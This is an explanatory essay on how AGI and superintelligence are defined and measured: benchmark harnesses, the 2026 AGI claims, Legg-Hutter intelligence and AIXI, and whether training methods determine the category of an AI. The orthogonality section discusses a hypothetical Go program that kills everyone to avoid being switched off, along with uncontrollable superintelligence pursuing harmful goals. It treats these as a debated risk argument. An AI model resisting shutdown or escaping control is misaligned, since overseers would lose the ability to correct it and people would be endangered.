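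The harness has a large effect on scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. In July, OpenAI had found that two settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

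The model still matters a great deal. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Much of the September press coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a gap that reflects both a better model and a different harness.

There are good reasons for both ways of testing. A standard harness treats every company's model alike, but making a system discard its reasoning after each move is a strange handicap, like asking a chess player to forget everything except a few notes. Burnell and colleagues argue for evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this awkwardly makes the same model seem more intelligent when given better software. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events becomes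 a test of searching. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools.

GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory raises the same problem. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes models as faking persistence when they take in very long texts or look up stored records. But people also use diaries to remember things, and an employer may not care where an assistant stores its memories as long as it finds the right one.

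Whether to classify the model or the whole deployed system depends on the question. For predicting what AI will do to jobs, or what damage it could cause, the whole system is the right thing to classify, and anyone reporting a result should describe the harness. The effect of training is a different question, because training sets only the model's parameters. Astra's parameters were the same in both runs, so training alone cannot explain the 37-point gap. If the category belongs to the whole system, no training method can fully determine it.

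### The claims of 2026

Days after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 on the way, so Huang was not a neutral judge. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more tentative, speaking of the beginning of "the AGI era" and adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

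AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and it has never been evaluated on many of the other proposed tests. The society concludes that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. ARC Prize itself warns against treating a top score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

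One test in the comparison comes from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The imaginary system with eight perfect scores and two zeros would pass a test like this.

The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Around the time of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't make Astra an AGI.

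Two results from November 2026 show how uneven AI's abilities have become. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unresolved since 1859 and was perhaps the hardest problem in mathematics. In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported the best score so far on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3%, up from a best of 2.5% a year earlier. This index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Even the best agent still falls short of that standard on most projects.

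The 41.3% doesn't show that the agent is below the level of a typical person, however. The projects come from many trades, and the comparison each time is with a professional in that trade. No freelancer could do all of them, and a well-educated adult might do worse than 41.3%. Which comparison is right depends on the definition:

| Definition | Whom the system must match | Do the best systems of late 2026 qualify? |
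| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | People who do the work for pay | No; 41.3% is less than "most", and much paid work is physical |
| Competent AGI, in *Levels of AGI* | The median skilled adult, on most cognitive tasks | Perhaps close, but the framework has no complete test |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, in all ten domains | Unproven; their scores stop at GPT-5's 57% |
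| Chollet's learning efficiency | People's efficiency at learning new things | Yes on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter; no if training data counts |

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already argued that AI has human-level intelligence, mainly on the evidence of how language models behave, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February. They wrote that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" by reasonable standards, once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of thinking (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They have a point about fairness. Nobody is good at everything, so a standard that an AI fails because of any weakness would exclude every human being.

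In a published reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and in Vannacci's view this explains the models' behaviour without supposing intelligence. To establish AGI, Vannacci argues, researchers would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

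That standard seems impossible for any engineered system to meet, since every machine that works does so because of its mechanism. People would apparently stop being intelligent too if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a person solves one. Vannacci's objection is better as an argument about understanding, which is Searle's question, than about breadth of ability.

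Ben Goertzel, who edited the book that popularised the term, is unconvinced for a more practical reason. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a high bar, because a system that did nothing beyond the abilities of a leading AI researcher could still be well above the average adult.

### Is the term too vague to be useful?

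Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, think people should stop taking the term AGI seriously. They write that it "lacks a precise meaning", and cite OpenAI's charter, the $100 billion threshold and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he has no one-sentence definition. Their larger complaint is that promises of AGI attract enormous investment and help companies avoid accountability. They connect these promises with a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed.

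They are right that definitions serve interests. Fletcher and Khan similarly call the companies' definitions political instruments. But a misused term can still mean something. Sellers misuse "organic" too, but some food does come from farms that use no synthetic pesticides.

A more serious charge is that the term "AGI" is imprecise, which combines two problems. One is vagueness, which affects most useful words. A child doesn't become an adult on a particular day, yet a six-year-old clearly isn't an adult and a forty-year-old clearly is. Similarly, AlphaZero's chess network is clearly not general, while a system that could do any desk job as well as an ordinary employee clearly would be. These clear cases give the term meaning, even if GPT-6 Astra falls somewhere between them.

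Reynolds suggests that general intelligence could be real without having a sharp boundary if it is a cluster of abilities that usually occur together because they support one another. Memory supports learning, for example, and learning supports planning. Biologists think of species in a similar way, and a bird that can't fly is still a bird. On this view, a missing ability matters more when more depends on it, so a checklist that weights all abilities equally leaves out something important.

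The other problem is ambiguity. Huang, Goertzel and Hendrycks may mean different things by "AGI", and evidence can't settle that kind of dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, attributing much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differing definitions. Writers can avoid this problem by stating which definition they use. For example, people can check the claim that "AI agents now match professionals on most remote freelance projects", which was false in November 2026.

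A vague boundary causes more trouble when money or law depends on it. Governments deal with the vagueness of "adult" by choosing an age, and a contract or safety rule that mentions AGI needs a similar cutoff. The boundary may also be the wrong thing to watch for catastrophic risk. A system that can break into computer networks better than any person is dangerous even if it scores 0 for long-term memory, and it could do great harm before anyone agreed to call it general.

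## Superintelligence: how far above human, and at what

Some programs already do one thing far better than any person, so being superhuman at one task isn't enough for superintelligence. Anyone who defines the term has to decide how many tasks the system must be superhuman at, by how much, and whether to compare it with one person or with thousands working together.

### From the cleverest person to whole research fields

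In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with individuals, so the machine has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at writing novels, but not a whole laboratory working together. Good expected the first such machine to be an artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, but that guess isn't part of his definition. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion".

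In the most quoted definition today, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a superintelligence is a mind that performs far better than people "in virtually all domains of interest". This is looser than Good's "all", so a superintelligence could be bad at a few things. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) also quotes the sentences that follow, in which Bostrom leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. The definition therefore allows a superintelligence to come from any training method.

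Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) lists as speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would finish a year's work in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing person or institution. A quality superintelligence thinks better, in roughly the way that people think better than chimpanzees. This kind of advantage is hard to make up with more time or more minds, since a chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not work out algebra.

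Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar than Good did. On virtually every kind of task that people care about, they require a system to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. For example, it would have to do better within a year than 30,000 experts could with 300,000 years of combined work. Nobody could run the comparison for more than a few problems, so it is more useful as an indication of scale than as a test.

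The speed requirement can't hold for every task. A study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, whoever runs it, unless a simulation can replace it. Genewein and colleagues list this as a limit on any superintelligence, along with the speed of light, the energy computation requires and mathematical questions that no program can answer. These limits don't show whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

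Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system would qualify if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Chess programs seem to have reached this point, since a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Genewein and colleagues reject this definition for two reasons. It might be much harder to meet, because people with AI tools might still contribute something to systems already far beyond any human organisation. It also suggests that people would have no role left, although somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people want.

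For some tasks, though, a program can meet the obsolescence bar without being far above human level. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program gains nothing from human help, but people can play perfectly too.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

All these definitions compare machines with people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also helped write *From AGI to ASI*, tried to measure intelligence without mentioning people. They started from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

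An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is:

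Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter limit this total to at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long record of random coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight just under one in a million.

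Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people, for example, would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it earns almost no reward outside chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward and mostly repeats them. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the weights let the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. The task of designing a drug surely takes far more than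 100 bits to specify. Unfortunately, if a superintelligence outperformed people mainly at tasks like that, its advantage would hardly affect its score.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI, a learning algorithm rather than a trained model, works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, in proportion to 2^(−K).
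2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted the observation badly lose probability.
3. It considers all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for what it would learn along the way.

AIXI doesn't do best in every environment, because it can be unlucky while it is still learning. But no other agent has a higher weighted total.

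Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. However long it waited, some of those programs might still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will ever finish. Even if the complexities were known, AIXI would have to weigh infinitely many environments before each move. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) instead estimates a score by generating random programs, using them as environments and testing an agent in each.

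AIXI is a theoretical upper limit on superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum from human-level AGI through ASI to AIXI, but they don't say what score a system would need to count as AGI or ASI.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. One language may have a built-in command for something that takes fifty lines in another. In the theory, the language corresponds to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, and someone has to choose it.

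Suppose that there are only two environments, a maze and a guessing game. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the game, while agent B can expect 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the game. On the first reference machine, the shortest program for the maze has 2 bits and the shortest for the game has 4. The second machine has a built-in instruction that helps with guessing games, so the game needs only 2 bits, but the maze needs 5. (Real environments would need many more.)

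| Reference machine | Weight of the maze | Weight of the game | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.238 | 0.3/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.125 |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.9/32 + 0.2/4 = 0.078 | 0.3/32 + 0.8/4 = 0.209 |

A's score is nearly twice B's on the first machine and less than half of B's on the second, although neither agent has changed. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant number of bits. The choice of machine is therefore unimportant for many purposes, but here the complexity is in the exponent, so the maze's three extra bits divide its weight by eight.

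*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score from near zero to near the maximum. In one example environment, the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. With the right choice of machine, an AIXI built for a different machine can score close to zero, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

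The usual reply is that such machines are rigged and that a sensible person would choose a simple one. Legg and Hutter had already suggested a simple machine in 2007, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the one with the fewest internal states. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which is plausible, but they didn't prove it. Leike and Hutter discuss requiring that the chosen machine and a standard one be able to imitate each other with short programs, but they object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement might not even exclude the rigged machine above, which needs about ten extra bits to run any ordinary program, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand.

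Under another proposal, which uses no weights, one agent is more intelligent than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg-Hutter measure as one of a family of measures that use different weights, and an agent with this kind of advantage would never rank lower on any of them. However, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has such an advantage over another when all computable environments count. If two agents ever act differently, some environment treats them identically up to that moment, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing.

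So a useful comparison has to exclude environments that nobody cares about, or give them little weight, and people have to decide which those are. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the measure literally, and mention restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest. The more of these tasks a system leads on, the less their weights matter. A system that beats people at virtually everything scores higher overall unless most of the weight falls on the exceptions. Choosing the weights is therefore a less serious problem for an obvious superintelligence than for today's AI models, which are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

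### Four hard cases

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better at this than any person. It can do almost nothing else, so it isn't a superintelligence as Good, Bostrom or Genewein and colleagues define the term. Bostrom also uses the phrase "domain-specific" superintelligence for such systems, and Erler and Müller give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples. Leaving out "domain-specific" can mislead, because superintelligence in this narrower sense has existed since Deep Blue in 1997.

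A million copies of a system with the ability of an average adult are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues allow millions of instances of a system to count as a single ASI, and a collective is one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. But numbers alone do not make a group superintelligent. A million average chess players who voted on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster. The copies would be most useful for work that divides up easily, such as reading every patent ever filed.

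A million copies at expert level, by contrast, would do a million years of expert work every year, more than three times the 300,000 in the earlier example. So they could meet the bar set by Genewein and colleagues on any task they could divide among themselves without losing too much to coordination. Whether they are a superintelligence depends as much on how well they work together as on how intelligent each one is.

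Suppose a single system performs at expert level in every field but no higher. It doesn't meet Good's definition, because in each field some people are as good. It meets Bostrom's if he means average adults, whom it greatly exceeds at medicine, law and engineering, but not if he means doctors, lawyers and engineers. Genewein and colleagues call it a form of superintelligence that falls between their definitions of AGI and ASI. This seems reasonable, because breadth is itself an advantage. Someone planning a vaccine factory needs to know about viruses, industrial chemistry and planning law, and no person is an expert in all three. A team of specialists can cover them, but its members have to spend time explaining things to one another.

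The last case concerns human performance, which rises as people's tools improve. Good predicted that people working closely with machines would achieve the best intellectual results until an ultraintelligent machine existed, but his definition doesn't specify whether the cleverest person may use a computer. If people may use any technology they can invent, no system can ever count as superintelligent, because people could build a superintelligence and have it do the task. To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues limit people to the technology available in 2010.

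By that standard, AI may already be superhuman on a few problems. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Tens of thousands of coordinated experts have never spent ten years on either problem, so nobody can be sure whether they would have matched the AI. Meeting the standard on virtually all tasks is much harder, and the best AI agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

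A fixed baseline is useful for measuring progress, but it can mislead people about risk. Whether a system could break into a power grid depends on the defences at the time, and the defenders may have powerful AI of their own. A system could outperform any team from 2010 and still fail to break in. A system well short of superintelligence could also do great damage to people who hadn't updated their software.

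### Does intelligence have a single scale?

People are good at different things, and no single measure of intelligence can rank a brilliant poet against a brilliant engineer. The abilities of AI systems are even more uneven, so it may make no sense to describe a system as "far above" human intelligence.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. He counts one agent as more intelligent than another if it is higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. Similarly, in a decathlon, the scoring tables determine who wins when one athlete is better at throwing and another at running, but an athlete who wins all ten events wins under any sensible tables.

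This reply lets us compare people with a superintelligence, but it rules out many other comparisons. By Häggström's rule, neither the poet nor the engineer is more intelligent, and a chatbot that knows more law than any judge but can't remember the previous day's conversation is neither more nor less intelligent than the judge. Even a superintelligence might not count as more intelligent than people if it were worse at one minor thing, which is probably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all". The objection is a bigger problem for precise claims, such as a chart that shows AI passing a village idiot and then Einstein at specific heights on a vertical axis, because nobody has justified the scale such a chart needs.

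### General intelligence and skill at reaching goals

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, aimed at a common argument for existential risk from AI. The argument has two premises:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)

Together, these suggest that a system beyond anyone's control might pursue goals that are disastrous for humanity.

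Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The second is plausible for what they call instrumental intelligence, which is just skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. People can also consider whether their goals are good, and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A system that surpassed people at everything should be able to do that too, so it isn't obvious that it could have just any goal.

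Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo. In the usual stories about risk, such a program realises that it can't win at Go if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program capable of this reasoning would never consider that some things are more important than winning at Go. If, like the real AlphaGo, it can't think about anything beyond the board, they see no reason for it to be an existential risk.

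Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program can consider changing its goal, but it can only judge the change by whether it helps to win at Go. By that standard, giving up Go is nearly always a mistake, though there are exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to stop it from ever winning unless it changes its goal. Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. Anyone can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept it.

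Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves some of this unsettled. Perhaps anyone who fully understood that killing is wrong would be motivated not to kill, in which case a superintelligence might become ethical by thinking hard enough. Müller and Cannon consider whether a system could have the moral insight without the motivation, but think this would need a separate argument.

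Müller and Cannon are right that the two notions differ. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score but can't revise the rewards it is maximising, whereas Bostrom's "virtually all domains" presumably include ethical reasoning. But the case for risk requires only that a system could be superintelligent and still have harmful goals, not that intelligence and goals are completely independent. Human history gives this some support, since many highly intelligent people who could reflect on their goals have done terrible things. Even perfect reflection might not favour humanity. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

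Häggström's reply has a weakness too, because it assumes that the system has one fixed final goal. If the Go program did give up Go for something worthier, Häggström would say that winning at Go was never its whole goal. That makes the argument true only by definition, and real systems may not have goals of this kind. People mostly don't, and a language model trained on human writing might not either. How dangerous a superintelligence would be therefore depends partly on what goals its training gave it, which can't be worked out from a definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon agree that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

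## Does each category have its own training method?

The definitions of general intelligence and superintelligence mostly don't specify how a system learned what it can do. Popular explanations of AI, however, often give each category its own training method, usually supervised learning for weak AI and unsupervised learning for strong AI.

### Where the pairing comes from

Machine Design's *What's the Difference Between Weak and Strong AI?* (2017), a short article for engineers, traces the two categories to "the difference between supervised and unsupervised programming". Its examples of weak AI are chess programs and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which match input to stored information and give a programmed response. The article compares this to a function, Y = f(X). Strong AI instead uses "clustering and association", so nobody can be sure what it will do. For example, a home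 computer might associate "good morning" with the coffee maker and start turning it on by itself. The article's other example is a program that taught itself to play 49 Atari games.

"Supervised programming" isn't a standard term, and it confuses programming with supervised learning. A programmer can write a rule that turns on the television whenever somebody says "on" and "TV", which involves no training. In supervised learning, people provide examples with answers, and an algorithm finds the rule. The chess computer Deep Blue is a clear case of weak AI, but supervised learning didn't produce it. It relied mostly on knowledge that its engineers had written in.

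Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, quote the article's sentence in a proposal for assessing the risks of AI products. They add that people must enter every possible scenario into a weak AI by hand, and that Deep Blue's engineers programmed in all its moves. Both claims are wrong, because a network trained on labelled photographs can label a new photograph, and Deep Blue chose its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, most of which nobody had ever seen.

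For Chassang and colleagues, strong AI tends to cover unsupervised and semi-supervised programs. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version, in which an initial classifier, trained on a small labelled set, labels the rest of the data. Chassang and colleagues also write that no proper example of strong AI exists yet, but people had already been using unsupervised programs for decades. So they presumably don't think that every unsupervised program is strong, but they don't specify the connection.

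Their scheme is a table with eight columns, and systems lower in the table are supposed to carry higher risks. The column for learning methods runs from supervised learning at the top to unsupervised learning at the bottom. On that column alone, an unsupervised program that groups a shop's customers would rank as riskier than a supervised network that picks targets for a missile. Assessors also have to choose exactly one method for each system, so a language model like K2-Horizon, which learned by several methods in turn, has no correct entry. But breadth has its own column, so the table can at least classify a system as both unsupervised and narrow.

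IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021) separates weak from strong AI by their need for human help rather than for labels. Weak AI relies on people to set up its learning algorithm and provide relevant data, while strong AI can grow faster with human input but doesn't require it. Needing human help is different from needing labels, since a language model can do without human labels in pretraining but still learns from text that people wrote. A system can also be narrow without learning from human examples, as AlphaZero is, having needed no human games. IBM may mean that a strong AI could go on learning new tasks without an engineer's help, which would be a claim about what the finished system can do, not about how its developers trained it.

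None of these three accounts gives a training method for superintelligence. IBM mentions "super AI", but only as something that would surpass strong AI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer. It defines a level for systems that keep improving themselves without help across many kinds of tests, and compares that level to superintelligent performance. But self-improvement isn't a training method, since a system could improve itself by writing labelled examples for its successor, designing better rewards or inventing something new. Genewein and colleagues discuss four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, and several could operate at once.

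### Five claims that the pairing could make

Someone who says that strong AI "comes from" learning without labels could mean at least five different things.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | "Strong AI" means AI that learned without labels | Cases that the definition puts in an absurd category |
| Necessity | No system can become general without such learning | A general system that learned only from labelled examples |
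| Sufficiency | Every system that learns without labels is general | A narrow system that learned without labels |
| Ceiling | Other methods can take a system only up to a certain level, however much data and computation they use | A system that passes the supposed limit |
| Contribution | Learning without labels makes general ability likelier or cheaper | Equally good results from other methods at the same cost |

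The necessity claim doesn't follow from the ceiling claim. If labelled examples could never produce general ability, another method would be needed, but it wouldn't have to be unsupervised learning.

### Narrow systems that learned without labels

Sufficiency is the easiest claim to test because a single counterexample refutes it. The k-means program that sorts customers into groups learns without labels and can't do anything else. Newer methods produce narrow systems too. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes self-supervised models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of their data. One is BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Another learned from calcium imaging, a technique that makes active brain cells light up, and no one would expect that model to read text.

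The Atari program that Machine Design offers under strong AI is a more interesting case. It is the deep Q-network (DQN), and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explain that DeepMind gave it only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. For each action, the network estimates the total future score that the action will lead to. After a move, the algorithm calculates a better estimate:

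target = points just scored + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for slightly less. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" was 5.0, the move scored 1 point, and the highest estimate for the next screen is 4.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.46, so the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the estimate for "left" slightly. DeepMind trained the network on random samples from a store of earlier play, and the network performed much worse without this store.

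DQN learns by reinforcement, with the game's score as its reward, not by clustering. The way it adjusts its network closely resembles regression, a supervised method, except that the target comes from the game and the network's own estimates instead of a person. The formula Y = f(X) doesn't separate the two categories, because every trained network turns inputs into outputs.

DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On more than half of the games, it scored above 75%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional player's score. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. But as *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018) points out, each agent can play only one game. If chess programs are weak AI, as Machine Design says, then a Breakout program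 is too.

### A general algorithm can produce narrow models

Kumaran and Hassabis call DQN a "general purpose learning agent". This fairly describes the algorithm, since the same network design and settings worked for every game. But DeepMind ran the algorithm separately for each game, so the trained models are narrow, like AlphaZero's, and each can play only one game.

Reinforcement learning can train one network to play several games. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) trained DQN networks on eight games at once for comparison with another method. One version used the same list of 18 actions for every game and ignored any that were invalid in the current one. So the number of games a network trained on was its developers' choice.

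*Policy Distillation* (2015) fits the pairing even less well. The researchers trained a separate DQN "teacher" for each of ten games, then used the trained teachers' play to train a single "student" network on all ten games by supervised learning. Machine Design's pairing would make the student weak AI and its teachers strong AI, even though the student covered ten games and each teacher only one.

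The experiment shows that the method used to train the final network doesn't reliably indicate how broad its abilities are. The student was still narrow, though, and it had advantages, including four times as many parameters and a separate output section for each game. It also depended on teachers that had learned by reinforcement, so the experiment doesn't show that supervised learning could have produced the same skills from scratch.

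Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, recommend distinguishing the learning algorithm, the data and the trained model. Their main concern is bias, which they attribute entirely to the data. That goes too far, because an algorithm that minimises the average error will favour common cases over rare ones, and a different algorithm could weight both equally. The range of tasks a model can do also depends on the algorithm as well as the data. DQN trained on one game learns only that game, but better data can't make up for an unsuitable algorithm. For example, running k-means on all the text on the internet would group similar documents but wouldn't produce a chatbot.

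Comparisons with AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, can go wrong for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A newly started AIXI knows no French, so any chatbot would beat it at translating a French sentence. That comparison counts the chatbot's training but gives AIXI none. A fairer one would give AIXI the same training data first, or would compare AIXI with the whole procedure that produced the chatbot and measure how well each does over its lifetime, including the time spent learning. A specialised algorithm might still win on a particular set of tasks, and AIXI is guaranteed to win only if the set is broad enough.

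A trained model can also learn, so the line between a learning algorithm and a trained model isn't completely sharp. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 while its parameters stayed fixed, whereas DQN needs a new training run for every game. Some definitions of AGI require the ability to pick up new skills. To meet them, a trained model must either keep changing its parameters or have acquired a way to learn without changing them.

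### Is learning without labels necessary?

It is more plausible that unsupervised learning is necessary, since the leading language models all start by learning to predict the next word in unlabeled text. Surveys disagree on whether this method, called self-supervised learning, counts as unsupervised. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) treats it as a kind of unsupervised learning turned into a supervised problem by generating labels. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) distinguishes the two because unsupervised learning has no supervision at all.

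According to *Materials science in the era of large language models* (2024), self-supervised training uses the same calculation as supervised training but replaces the human label, y, with a transformation of the input, y = f(x). For next-word prediction, the transformation shifts the text by one word. If the input is "The cat sat on the", the targets are "cat sat on the mat".

The result of training does not depend on who attaches the labels. Suppose people read through K2-Horizon's pretraining text and typed in the correct next token at every point. The algorithm would receive the same data and, with the same random settings, produce the same parameters. The model would be as broad as the original, although it would have learned entirely from human labels.

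A person typing one token a second without a break would need nearly 480,000 years to produce this many labels. In practice, training on this scale requires labels that take almost no human work. That is a good reason to expect the broadest systems to use self-supervised learning, but the obstacle is the work of labelling, not a limit on what supervised learning can do.

Next-word prediction also may not be the only way to get there. In 1930, almost every powered aeroplane had a propeller, but powered flight doesn't require one.

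Experts have made more careful claims about what strong AI requires. Hanssen and Nichele list seven points of agreement between Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two prominent researchers who disagree about a lot. Both thought that machine learning is necessary for strong AI, but that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is not sufficient for cognition on its own. They also thought that model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions pay off without learning to predict how the world will respond, was not the answer. DQN, the Atari method, is model-free, so neither would have accepted it as a way to build strong AI.

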